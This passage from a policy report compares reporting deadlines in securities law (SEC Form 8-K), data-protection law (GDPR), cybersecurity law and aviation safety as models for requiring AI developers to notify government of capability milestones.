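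The SEC dropped some of the events that were harder to date. One proposed item would have made companies report losing an important customer, but a customer may reduce its orders gradually, and companies objected that they couldn't tell on which day the loss had occurred. The SEC agreed and removed the item. It also removed non-binding letters of intent, after companies said that few of these letters led to a completed deal and others warned that publishing them would cause speculation.

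Both problems would come up with AI. A model that gets slightly better at research with every update is like the customer who orders slightly less each month. A high score on a test that has been run only once may not be reproduced, just as a letter of intent may not lead to a deal.

For some other events, the four days start when somebody reaches a conclusion. If a company's assets have lost value, for example, the four days run from the day its board or an authorized officer concludes that the company must record a material loss, which may be a year after the assets began losing value. The company doesn't need to file Form 8-K at all if it reaches that conclusion while preparing its quarterly accounts and discloses the loss in the quarterly report.

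This gives companies some control over the date, but for one item the SEC also lets a company's outside auditor trigger a filing. A company must file when its board or an authorized officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts because of an error. It must also file if the auditor tells it to act to stop people from relying on an audit report, even if the board disagrees. A capability rule could similarly let an outside evaluator's finding start the reporting period, so that a developer couldn't postpone its report by never reaching a conclusion.

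The SEC also made the four-day deadline easier to meet by requiring less information. It dropped a plan to make companies with faulty accounts explain how they would fix them, after companies said they might not know so soon. A company that appoints a new chief executive before settling the employment contract can file without the terms, as long as it says they are missing. It must then file an amendment within four business days after the terms become available.

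#### Protection for late filers

The 2004 release gave seven of the items a safe harbor, a limited protection from legal liability. The seven included major contracts, losses in asset value and a company's own finding that its accounts were unreliable. The SEC protected these items because they may require managers to decide quickly whether an event is material or whether they have to report it.

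If a company misses the deadline for one of these items, neither the SEC nor shareholders can treat the missing form alone as securities fraud, though the SEC can still punish the company for filing late. The company can also still use a short form to register new shares for sale. It would lose that right for 12 months if it missed the deadline for most other items.

The protection ends when the company's next quarterly or annual report is due, so a company that overlooked a contract in February has to disclose it in its report for that quarter or risk a fraud claim. The protection never covers false statements in a form the company did file. It also doesn't remove separate duties to disclose, such as the duty not to hold back material news while selling the company's own shares to the public. A listed AI developer that sold shares the week after Monday's test could have to disclose the result,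 whatever Form 8-K requires.

A developer judging a capability from early test results would face the same kind of quick decision, so lawmakers who set a four-day deadline have good reason to include similar protection. Ideally, the law would excuse an honest mistake about whether the result counted as a milestone, but only until the next periodic report.

The American Bar Association had suggested that if the SEC insisted on faster reports of subjective events, companies could report them every two weeks instead of after each one, since they would find such events through regular internal reviews. The SEC didn't adopt this, but it would suit AI developers rather well. If a developer reviewed its test results every second Friday, a milestone would wait one week for review on average and two weeks at most, and nobody would have to agree on the exact day the model reached it.

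### The cybersecurity item

In 2023, the SEC voted 3–2 to add Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, to Form 8-K. It is the form's closest match to a capability report. A company that finds an intruder in its network often doesn't know at first what the intruder took, just as a developer with one surprising score doesn't know how much its model can do.

Lawyers who help companies respond to breaches objected to the deadline from the start, as Kochman (2022) reported in *Critics Of SEC Data Breach Rules Question 4-Day Deadline*. They thought breaches were much less clear-cut than the naming of a new chief executive, and that applying the same deadline to both could confuse investors or interfere with investigations.

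The rule eases this problem by starting the four business days only when the company decides that the breach is material. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' alerts, the company has to make this decision "without unreasonable delay following discovery," but the rule sets no number of days. If a company discovers a breach on Monday, June 1, and decides on Friday, June 12, that it is material, its form is due on Thursday, June 18, which is 17 days after discovery.

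The form mainly covers the incident's effect on the company. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that the SEC dropped a proposed requirement to report whether the company had fixed the problem. If some required information is still unavailable, the company files without it and amends the form within four business days of getting it. So if the company in the example learned on Monday, June 22, what the breach would cost, it would have to amend the form by Friday, June 26. An incident that takes months to investigate could need several amendments.

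A company can delay the report on security or safety grounds only if the U.S. Attorney General tells the SEC that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, or up to 120 days for a very narrow category of incidents. A similar rule for AI would also need to name an official who could decide quickly, because a developer would otherwise have four business days to persuade officials who had never heard of the model.

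#### Deciding that something is material

An event is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Strauss and colleagues point out that courts weigh how probable an event is against how large its effects would be, so a company doesn't need to be certain before it reports. If investigators think a breach has a 20 percent chance of costing a company half its revenue, investors would want to know.

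This is a better standard for capabilities than waiting for proof. A developer might think there is an even chance that Monday's score is real and its model can do a junior researcher's whole job. That would change so much that an even chance is enough to justify a confidential notice.

The rule's weakness is the phrase "without unreasonable delay." One company might take three days to decide and another might take 30. Anyone challenging the slower company would have to show what its investigators knew and when, and most of that evidence is inside the company. A capability rule that copied the phrase could avoid much of this problem by adding a deadline, such as ten days from the first result, by which the developer would have to report even if it were still undecided.

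It's hard to say how much the four-day deadline itself has achieved. Strauss and colleagues judge that the cyber rule "seems to have worked," with more timely and comparable disclosures, and that companies appear to be spending more on cybersecurity. But they also credit strong enforcement and say that companies adapted easily because earlier guidance had prepared them. The SEC had published guidance on cyber disclosures as early as 2011, 12 years before the rule. AI developers would have had much less practice at reporting capabilities.

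### The campaign for repeal

The SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose less information that investors don't need. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked the public how to revise the main body of disclosure rules so that they require only material information. In May 2026, the agency proposed changes that would let more than 80 percent of public companies disclose less.

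Five banking and securities associations responded to his request for comments by urging the SEC to rescind the cyber rule, Item 1.05, as they had in a petition the year before. In their April 10 letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they argued that companies could disclose material breaches well enough through Item 8.01 and their periodic reports. Item 1.05 was still in force when they wrote.

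Repeal would remove the fixed deadline, because Item 8.01 doesn't have one. A company might still disclose a serious breach quickly, to reassure customers or avoid a lawsuit, but this would depend more on its own judgment. Disclosure of cyber incidents would then be close to how disclosure of AI capabilities works now.

Much of the letter is about a companion rule, Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The associations warned that these descriptions could help attackers and argued that companies should share them confidentially with regulators instead.

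SIFMA notes that banks already do this, so people who oppose Item 1.05 could, without contradicting themselves, support a short deadline for telling a government office about a dangerous model.

The SEC is currently unlikely to add an AI item to Form 8-K. According to the letter, Atkins has already declined to require specific AI risk disclosures on the grounds that existing rules cover material information.

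### Investors and safety agencies

Even if the SEC added an AI item, it probably wouldn't cover capability milestones. Strauss and colleagues propose an item modeled on the cyber rule, but tie it to effects on a company's operations, customers or finances. They explicitly reject "an abstract AI capability" as the thing to report. This makes sense for investors, since Monday's result hasn't yet affected anyone's earnings.

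Companies' existing 8-K filings about AI also focus on business. Researchers at the Social Science Research Council collected 7,856 of them, filed by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing agreements and financial results. The researchers say the filings rarely mentioned risks, though they hadn't yet analyzed the full texts. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together accounted for well under 1 percent of the filings, so 8-Ks provide little information about AI at some of the companies that spend the most on it.

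Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Suppose a small listed developer and a trillion-dollar conglomerate each find that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The finding could threaten the small company's whole business but barely affect the conglomerate's share price. A safety agency would need both reports equally. A company without listed shares wouldn't have to file Form 8-K at all, however dangerous its model.

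Automated AI research is different because investors would probably care about it a great deal, but mainly as good news. A company might rush to announce that its model could replace junior researchers, or keep it quiet to avoid alerting rivals, but neither decision would depend much on whether the government had time to prepare.

Form 8-K is still a useful model for a short first notice that companies can amend later, but four business days is a stricter deadline without the cyber rule's separate period for deciding whether an event is material. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation has no such period, so a company could have to report Monday's result by Friday. Under the cyber rule, a company that discovered a breach on the same Monday might still be deciding on Friday whether it was material.

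## How does the 72-hour data-breach rule work?

European privacy law also lets a company look into an incident before its deadline starts, but the deadline is set in hours, and the report goes to a regulator instead of the public. The rule is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organizations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, defines a breach as any security failure that destroys, loses, alters or exposes such data. Examples include a hacker copying a customer database and a nurse emailing test results to the wrong patient.

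Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify its national regulator of a breach "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A company that has all the facts on the first day shouldn't wait until the third. If it misses the 72-hour deadline, it must still notify the regulator and explain the delay. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, for example if a thief stole an encrypted laptop without the key and the company has a backup of the data.

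Like the SEC's four days, the 72 hours look like a compromise. The European Commission's first draft, in 2012, gave companies 24 hours.

The notice describes what happened, whom it affected, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them, according to *Notification of data breaches*, a page from the Greek regulator, HDPA. A company that doesn't know all this yet sends what it has and must supply the rest in phases.

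Companies must also keep a record of every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions afterwards. This may be the part of Article 33 most worth copying for AI. A developer would keep a dated record of every test result that suggested a model had crossed a threshold, including the ones it dismissed as bugs. Without such a record, a regulator would struggle to tell whether the developer had dismissed a result honestly.

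### When is a company "aware"?

The regulation doesn't define "aware", but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the term in Guidelines 9/2022. A company is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (EDPB, 2022). After a tip or an alert, it may investigate for a short period before the 72 hours start. It must begin promptly and only needs to find out whether a breach happened, leaving the cause and full extent for later.

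The company also can't stay unaware by not looking, because the GDPR requires it to have technical and organizational measures for detecting breaches quickly.

But the guidelines don't say how many hours a short investigation can last, so they have much the same weakness as the SEC's "without unreasonable delay." Tavares, a member of the public, told the board in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* that "aware" was a bit vague. He also asked whether a company needs evidence of when it became aware, or can simply write one line giving the day.

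The 72-hour rule handles false alarms well. If a company reports a breach and its investigation later finds there was none, it can tell the regulator so, and it faces no penalty for having reported.

The 72 hours can start later when a contractor holds the data. If a payroll firm loses a client's data, it must tell the client without undue delay, and the board counts the client's 72 hours from when the client is told. A payroll firm that takes a week to tell the client therefore delays the report to the regulator by a week. AI developers sometimes hire outside evaluators to test their models, so a capability rule would also need a deadline for evaluators to give developers their results.

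### One breach, hour by hour

Suppose that someone breaks into the computers of a chain of dental clinics.

| Time | What happens | Position under Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | An alert shows that a receptionist's account copied a large file overnight | Suspicion: the company isn't aware yet but must start checking |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The receptionist says she was asleep, and engineers look for the file | Short investigation |
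| Tuesday, 20:00 | Logs show that the file held patient records and went to an unknown server | Awareness: the notice is due by Friday at 20:00 |
| Wednesday | The company locks the account and decides that the stolen records pose a high risk to patients | It must also tell the patients without undue delay |
| Friday, 15:00 | The company reports that the breach affected about 40,000 patients and that it doesn't know the cause | Initial notice, 67 hours after awareness |
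| Two weeks later | Investigators find that the breach affected 52,000 patients and began with a stolen password | Supplemental report |

The regulator gets the first notice 78 hours after the alert, but the company has met its deadline because the 72 hours began only when it became aware of the breach. The company's first estimate was 12,000 patients too low, which is acceptable because it corrected the number when it learned more. If the company had taken ten days to ask the receptionist where she was, the regulator could reasonably argue that the company should have been aware much sooner.

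In the AI example, Monday's test score would be the alert. The company would then check for leaked tasks and a faulty grading script before the 72 hours began. The clinics could tell from their logs within a day whether the file had left, but a developer may have to run new experiments to find out whether its model really has an ability.

### What the regulators receive

Regulators received an average of 363 breach notices a day from January 2024 to January 2025, or roughly 132,000 over the year, according to the law firm DLA Piper. CookieLawInfo (2021) reports that an analysis by Linklaters, another law firm, found an average increase in notices of 66 percent over the GDPR's first year. Neither figure shows whether breaches became more common or companies became more willing to report them.

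The national totals vary so much that organizations in different countries can't all be applying the rule the same way. Between May 2018 and January 2025, organizations sent 171,140 notices in the Netherlands, 167,454 in Germany, 24,329 in France and 11,096 in Italy. The Netherlands has less than a third of Italy's population but received 15 times as many notices, so its rate per person is about 50 times Italy's. It's hard to believe that Dutch organizations lose data 50 times as often. Some of them may report trivial mistakes, and some Italian ones may keep quiet about serious breaches, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributes.

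The European Commission thinks regulators receive so many notices partly because the threshold for reporting is low. Businesses told the Commission that reporting low-risk breaches was a burden, particularly for small companies, and the Commission added that handling the notices could take up a lot of regulators' resources. This is decent evidence of over-reporting, though it doesn't show what proportion of notices were useless. A notice about a minor breach can still help regulators spot a pattern, for example if it's the fifth that week about the same software.

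These totals don't separate late notices from prompt ones either. Regulators could count the notices that include reasons for lateness, but that would miss any company that gave a false date of awareness. A low count could therefore mean that companies report on time or that they claim to have become aware of breaches later than they did.

Fines are also a poor measure of how often companies report breaches late. In December 2020, Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to report a breach promptly and document it properly. The maximum fine for breaking Article 33 is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so Twitter paid less than a twentieth of the maximum. The case shows that a regulator will punish a late notice, at least when the records are also poor, but not how many late notices went unpunished.

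AI developers would send far fewer reports than companies send breach notices. The 2024 coordinated-disclosure proposal planned for between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, while Europe's privacy regulators receive 1,000 breach notices in under three days. A capability office is therefore less likely to be overwhelmed, and it could set a lower reporting threshold than a privacy regulator can. However, each report would take much longer to assess, because it is harder to judge a model's research ability than to understand a notice that a clinic lost some files.

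### The move to 96 hours

In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people. The proposal is part of the same simplification package as the 2026 amendments to the AI Act but is a separate bill. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the aim is to focus on higher-risk incidents, with a common reporting form for the whole EU.

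At present, companies must report a breach to the regulator if it poses some risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Under the proposal, the high-risk threshold would apply to both kinds of notice. The Commission expected this to save companies work and let regulators concentrate on serious cases, but said it couldn't give a precise figure for the savings.

The change would also make the company's own judgment matter more. If the dental chain decided that its breach posed only a moderate risk, it would tell neither the patients nor the regulator, and nobody outside the company would know enough to disagree. The main protection would be the duty to record every breach, which a June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) retains.

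The EU's data protection authorities support both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026). Their support carries some weight because they read the notices.

Hickman, a lawyer quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026), welcomes the extra day but expects it to make "very little difference" for most companies. He says first reports would still be very general because detailed information takes longer to collect. The dental chain would have had until Saturday evening instead of Friday evening, but it still wouldn't have known about the stolen password by then.

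Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, were also unsure about the extra day. In a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), negotiators changed the deadline from 96 hours back to 72. The presidency, the member state chairing the talks, explained why in a June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The presidency reasoned that if companies had to report only high-risk breaches, regulators should hear about them sooner, since highly sensitive data might be involved. It then restored the 96-hour deadline anyway, because several governments wanted more simplification and "a more ambitious text." Its explanation cites no evidence that companies needed the fourth day.

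The presidency's first argument was better. Raising the threshold leaves fewer and more serious breaches to report, which is a reason to keep the deadline short. Likewise, an AI rule that covers only a few grave milestones can reasonably require faster notice than one that covers every benchmark improvement.

The note also records many governments' complaints that the package had no impact assessment, although they were most worried about other parts of it, such as changes to the definition of personal data.

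The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* says talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis from early November, says the Council's position would extend deadlines but that no obligation has changed yet. Companies still have 72 hours to report a breach, and the lower reporting threshold still applies.

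### Two later designs

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, divides the report into three stages. It covers organizations that society depends on, such as power companies and hospitals. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. A power company that becomes aware of an attack at noon on March 2 must send the warning by noon on March 3 and the notice by noon on March 5. If it files the notice on March 5, the final report is due by April 5.

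The early warning can be very short. In it, the company mainly states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It can do this before finishing its investigation, so a 24-hour deadline is more practical than it sounds.

Under NIS2, the national authority or response team should also reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice. None of the American AI incident laws sets a comparable deadline for the office that receives the report. If a developer has to send an urgent warning on a Friday, the office should have to read it before Monday.

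A hospital that loses patient data in a cyberattack may have to report under both NIS2 and the GDPR. The Commission proposed one EU-wide portal for such reports, while the Council prefers a national entry point in each country.

The United States chose a different starting point in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies in critical sectors will have 72 hours to report a covered incident from when they "reasonably believe" it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, the 72 hours start at this belief, even if an investigation hasn't yet confirmed the incident. That sounds stricter than the GDPR's "reasonable degree of certainty," although the dental chain would probably have met both standards on Tuesday. It might have formed a reasonable belief at 14:00, when the receptionist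 said she had been asleep, and become reasonably certain six hours later.

Companies would also have to file a supplemental report when they obtained substantial new or different information.

None of this applies yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. After a lapse in its department's funding delayed meetings with industry, CISA said earlier this year that it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to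 report incidents to CISA.

Congress set the 72-hour deadline in 2022, so most of the debate since then has been about other parts of the rule. Companies objected that the proposed rule would cover too many of them, require too much sensitive information, and do too little to align with other reporting rules. They also warned that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

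Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act could face a similar delay, because it also sets the deadline but leaves the Commerce Department to decide much of who and what is covered. If Commerce took as long as CISA has, the deadline in a law passed in early 2027 would not take effect until the second half of 2031. Congress could avoid some of that delay by naming an initial set of covered developers and milestones in the statute and letting Commerce add to it.

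### Who could act within 72 hours?

The 72-hour notice goes to a regulator, not to the people whose data was exposed. Article 34 of the GDPR requires companies to tell those people "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. Breach rules are easy to defend because victims who hear of a breach can protect themselves, for example by taking ten minutes to cancel a card whose number was stolen. The 72-hour notice helps them indirectly, because the regulator can order a reluctant company to tell them. But the 72-hour limit reflects how soon a company can give an official a rough account more than how soon victims need to hear.

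Suppose a government office learns on Thursday afternoon, 72 hours after Monday's test, that an unreleased model can probably do a junior researcher's job. People whose data has leaked can cancel their bank cards, but there is no equivalent step here. The office could call the company, ask to see the test logs, check how well the company protects the model's weights and arrange for its own experts to repeat the test. With the right legal powers, it could also ask the company to limit internal use until those checks are done. Legislators and universities might want to know too, but they could do little of use by the weekend.

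Outsiders can do more with a report of a hacking ability. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, says the agency uses incident reports to warn potential targets. It can do this because a breach leaves evidence, such as the attackers' software and methods. A report that a model could break into power stations contains no such evidence, since nobody has attacked anything. But if the model found particular flaws during its tests, the agency could send details to the software's makers within hours so they could start on a fix.

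When the milestone concerns biological weapons, most of the useful steps in the first three days are up to the company, which can secure the weights, restrict who can use the model and postpone its release. Firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully, but they would need to know what to look for, and a short first notice probably couldn't include that information.

In all three cases, the developer already knows and is best placed to act quickly. A 72-hour notice helps if the office that receives it can check what the developer has done or make it do more. An office with no technical staff and no powers would gain little from hearing a week earlier, unless the developer planned to release the model during that week.

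## How does aviation occurrence reporting work?

Aviation regulators have the staff and powers to act on a report, and they use several deadlines. An American airline must report an accident immediately, while a European one can take up to three months to finish analyzing a minor defect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers "occurrences", which are safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected. Many occurrences hurt nobody, so aviation reporting is a closer precedent for capability milestones than data breach reporting is.

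| Who reports | What | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or other listed worker | A listed occurrence | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | Usually the employer |
| EU airline, airport, manufacturer or other organization | The same occurrence | 72 hours after the organization becomes aware of it | National authority or EU aviation agency |
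| The same EU organization | Preliminary analysis, if it has found a risk | 30 days after the worker's report | As above |
| The same EU organization | Final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the worker's report | As above |
| US aircraft operator | An accident or listed serious incident | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| US aircraft operator | Written report on an accident | 10 days | NTSB |
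| US manufacturer | Certain failures and defects | 24 hours after determining that one has occurred | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| US airline | Listed failures and defects in its aircraft | 96 hours | FAA |

### Separate deadlines for workers and companies

Suppose a mechanic in Europe finds a crack in a wing bracket at 9:00 on Monday, March 2. She must tell her airline by 9:00 on Thursday, March 5. If she uses all of that time, the airline must tell the authority by 9:00 on Sunday, March 8, six days after she found the crack. If the airline's analysis shows a safety risk, its preliminary results are due by April 4 and its final results by June 5.

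The mechanic's own deadline matters because the airline can't report a crack it doesn't know about. The state AI laws give employees no such deadline. Under the European system, whoever ran Monday's test would have until Thursday to tell a designated colleague, and the company would then have until Sunday to tell the government.

In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents. Its rules, published in the eCFR as *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, require the operator to notify the nearest NTSB office "by the most expeditious means available." The operator gives the basic facts it has, such as the aircraft's position and the number of people aboard. It must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a serious incident it files one only if the NTSB asks.

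The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and all records of the event until the NTSB takes or releases them. AI developers should have a similar duty. A company that reported Monday's result would keep the version of the model it tested, with the prompts and test logs, so that officials could repeat the test even if engineers had since replaced the model.

Manufacturers have a shorter deadline, but it starts later. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives them 24 hours to report certain failures to the FAA, which regulates American aviation. The rule also covers a defect that hasn't caused any trouble yet, if the manufacturer determines that it could cause one of the listed problems, such as an engine failure. ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, reproduces newer wording with the same deadline. The 24 hours begin only once the manufacturer "has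 determined" that a reportable defect has occurred, and the rule sets no deadline for deciding. A manufacturer could investigate for two months before deciding and still be on time if it reported within the next 24 hours.

A separate rule sets the 96-hour deadline for airlines. In 2000, the FAA also gave repair stations 96 hours, up from 72, according to its *Air carrier certification and operations*.

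### Published lists

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* lists the occurrences that people must report. It groups them by type of work, so that pilots, mechanics, controllers and airport staff can each find the ones that apply to them. The pilots' list includes any rejected take-off, a hard landing, a bird strike and a bomb threat. The NTSB has a shorter list of serious incidents, including an in-flight fire and the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays.

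These lists make short deadlines workable because people can usually recognize a listed event when it happens. A pilot who abandons a take-off knows it at once, and can spend the 72 hours writing the report instead of debating whether the event was important enough. Other items still need judgment, such as misreading an instrument, which a crew has to report only if the mistake endangered somebody or could have done so.

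An AI list could include the first score above 80 percent on a named set of research tasks. The company in the example would know on Monday whether it had such a score, even if it didn't yet know whether the score was real. But a company could avoid having to report by not running the test, whereas a rejected take-off happens whether or not anyone measures it. AI tests also go out of date quickly, so somebody would have to keep updating the list, as aviation regulators do with theirs. For example, the NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added several incidents that operators must report.

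### Protecting people who report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a page from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to a 1974 crash that revealed this lack of information sharing.

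The FAA started the program in April 1975 after hearing that many incidents went unreported because people feared punishment. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) offered to waive disciplinary action if somebody involved reported a violation within five days. Pilots had to send these reports to the FAA, which could punish them. In August, the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead and remove the names. NASA can't suspend a pilot's license, and the FAA expected people to report more if it never learned who they were.

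Pilots now have ten days to report a violation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) counts these from the violation or from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it. Martin, a lawyer who advises pilots, explains that an earlier revision formalized the second starting point. If the pilot reports in time, the FAA may still find a violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. This waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

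Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so a pilot who misses the ten-day deadline loses only the protection. AI rules could use a similar deadline for milestones that developers overlooked. Suppose a developer discovers in April that it missed a milestone in January. Under Moran's bill, the fine could grow by $2 million a day, which might tempt the developer to stay quiet. If the law waived the fine for an honest oversight reported within ten days of discovery, the developer would have a good reason to report it.

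The EU protects workers through a principle it calls "just culture." Employers may not punish people for what they report, and governments should not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report. National criminal law still applies, and the protection doesn't cover willful misconduct or very serious negligence.

This protects individuals, whereas Moran's bill mainly limits the use of reports against the company. An AI rule should do both. If Monday's score was wrong because an engineer let the test questions leak into the training data, that engineer might be the first to realize it and would need to be able to report it without losing their job.

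### How willing are people to report?

The EU's central database received 291,458 occurrence reports in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2015, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). That is about 800 a day, or more than twice the recent rate of data-breach notices. Air traffic also grew, but reports rose faster than a forecast that accounted for that growth. The regulation therefore probably increased reporting, though the forecast can't rule out other causes.

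In a survey, 45 of 71 respondents thought the system collected all dangerous occurrences. National authorities were overrepresented among the respondents, and they were more positive than industry about how complete the reporting was. The Commission found that paperwork and the lack of feedback from authorities made people less motivated to report. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they sent them.

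The protection was also weaker in practice than in law. The Commission found that 11 member states had not designated the body meant to enforce just culture, and only 4 of 31 participants at an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. A developer deciding whether to report a doubtful test result would want to know that the protection was real and that an official would read the report.

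The Commission couldn't establish how much the regulation had reduced accidents. The accident rate fell, but other safety measures were in force at the same time. The number of reports is better evidence of people's willingness to report than of lives saved by reporting.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded about 171 similar planes the next day, and by January 8 airlines had reported loose bolts on others. The accident could hardly have stayed secret, because passengers had filmed the hole. But outsiders wouldn't have known about the loose bolts unless the airlines had reported them, and those reports showed that the problem went beyond one plane.

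The reporting before the first fatal 737 MAX crash was much worse. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor caused a Lion Air MAX to push its nose down repeatedly on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew regained control with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. They logged some of the warnings but left out the continuous stall warning and the emergency procedure they had used. Another crew flew the same plane the next morning and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors. A 72-hour reporting window would have been far too long to prevent the crash, and even an immediate report would have helped only if it had included the missing facts.

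Boeing had known about a related defect since 2017. An alert that should have warned pilots when two sensors gave different readings didn't work on planes without an optional display. Boeing decided that this didn't affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

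An earlier report about the alert might not have prevented either crash, because the more serious problem was flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. But a 24-hour deadline has no effect while the manufacturer believes it has no safety problem to report.

### How well does the comparison hold?

Near misses are the aviation events most similar to capability milestones. If an airliner's crew has to follow an automatic warning to avoid a substantial risk of colliding with another airliner, the operator may have to notify the NTSB immediately, even if everyone lands safely. The aviation industry accepts a duty to report some events before anyone gets hurt, and AI developers could reasonably accept a similar one.

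But a near miss is easier to identify than a capability milestone. It happens at a particular moment and ends within seconds, often with two crews and a controller watching. Monday's result has no outside witnesses, and the model will still have the ability the next day.

Aviation reports are also numerous and fairly similar, so an analyst who receives 800 a day can find a pattern even if some are late or missing. A missing AI report would matter more, because a government office might receive only one report about a new capability before a second company reaches it.

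The office would also need to spend more on each report. The regulation costs national authorities in Europe about €7.7 million a year, or roughly €26 for each report in 2019. The budget in the 2024 coordinated-disclosure proposal for AI works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but only a few companies develop frontier models. An official who read about a model that could replace junior researchers could probably guess which company developed it. The Commission noticed a similar problem at small aviation firms, where colleagues could sometimes identify people from the circumstances described in a report. AI developers would therefore need legal protection that doesn't depend on anonymity.

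It would be a mistake to copy the American system's exceptions for products that aren't in service. The FAA's *AC 21-9B*, its guidance for manufacturers, says they needn't report a defect they catch before the product leaves their quality system. According to ARSA, the FAA also lets an airline delay its report when a plane is out of service for more than 72 hours, as long as it reports all the repairs within 96 hours of the plane's approval to fly again.

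These exceptions make sense because a plane in a factory or a hangar isn't carrying passengers. An unreleased model that engineers already use for their work is more like a plane in service.

AI developers could still use Europe's sequence of a quick notice followed by a fuller analysis, but they might need more time for the analysis. Many companies told the Commission that 30 days was too short for a preliminary analysis, and most industry respondents thought three months was too short for a final one. Yet these companies were mostly investigating familiar types of failure in machines they understood well.

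## How long does it take to confirm a capability?

AI companies and outside evaluators have usually taken between a few days and a month to check what a new frontier model can do. The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still developing in August 2026. After a few days of surprising test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed 25 days later, on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

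Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards during the same 25 days, so the checks alone may have taken less time. The case still resembles Monday's result because OpenAI had a surprising score, an unreleased model already in use inside the company, and good reasons to doubt one of its tests.

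### Checking the test

A developer would first check the program that graded the answers and the logs of what the model did. Engineers might find an obvious bug in an afternoon, but some errors last much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, contained wrong scores for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because the company had misconfigured the tests. OpenAI corrected the scores 19 days later.

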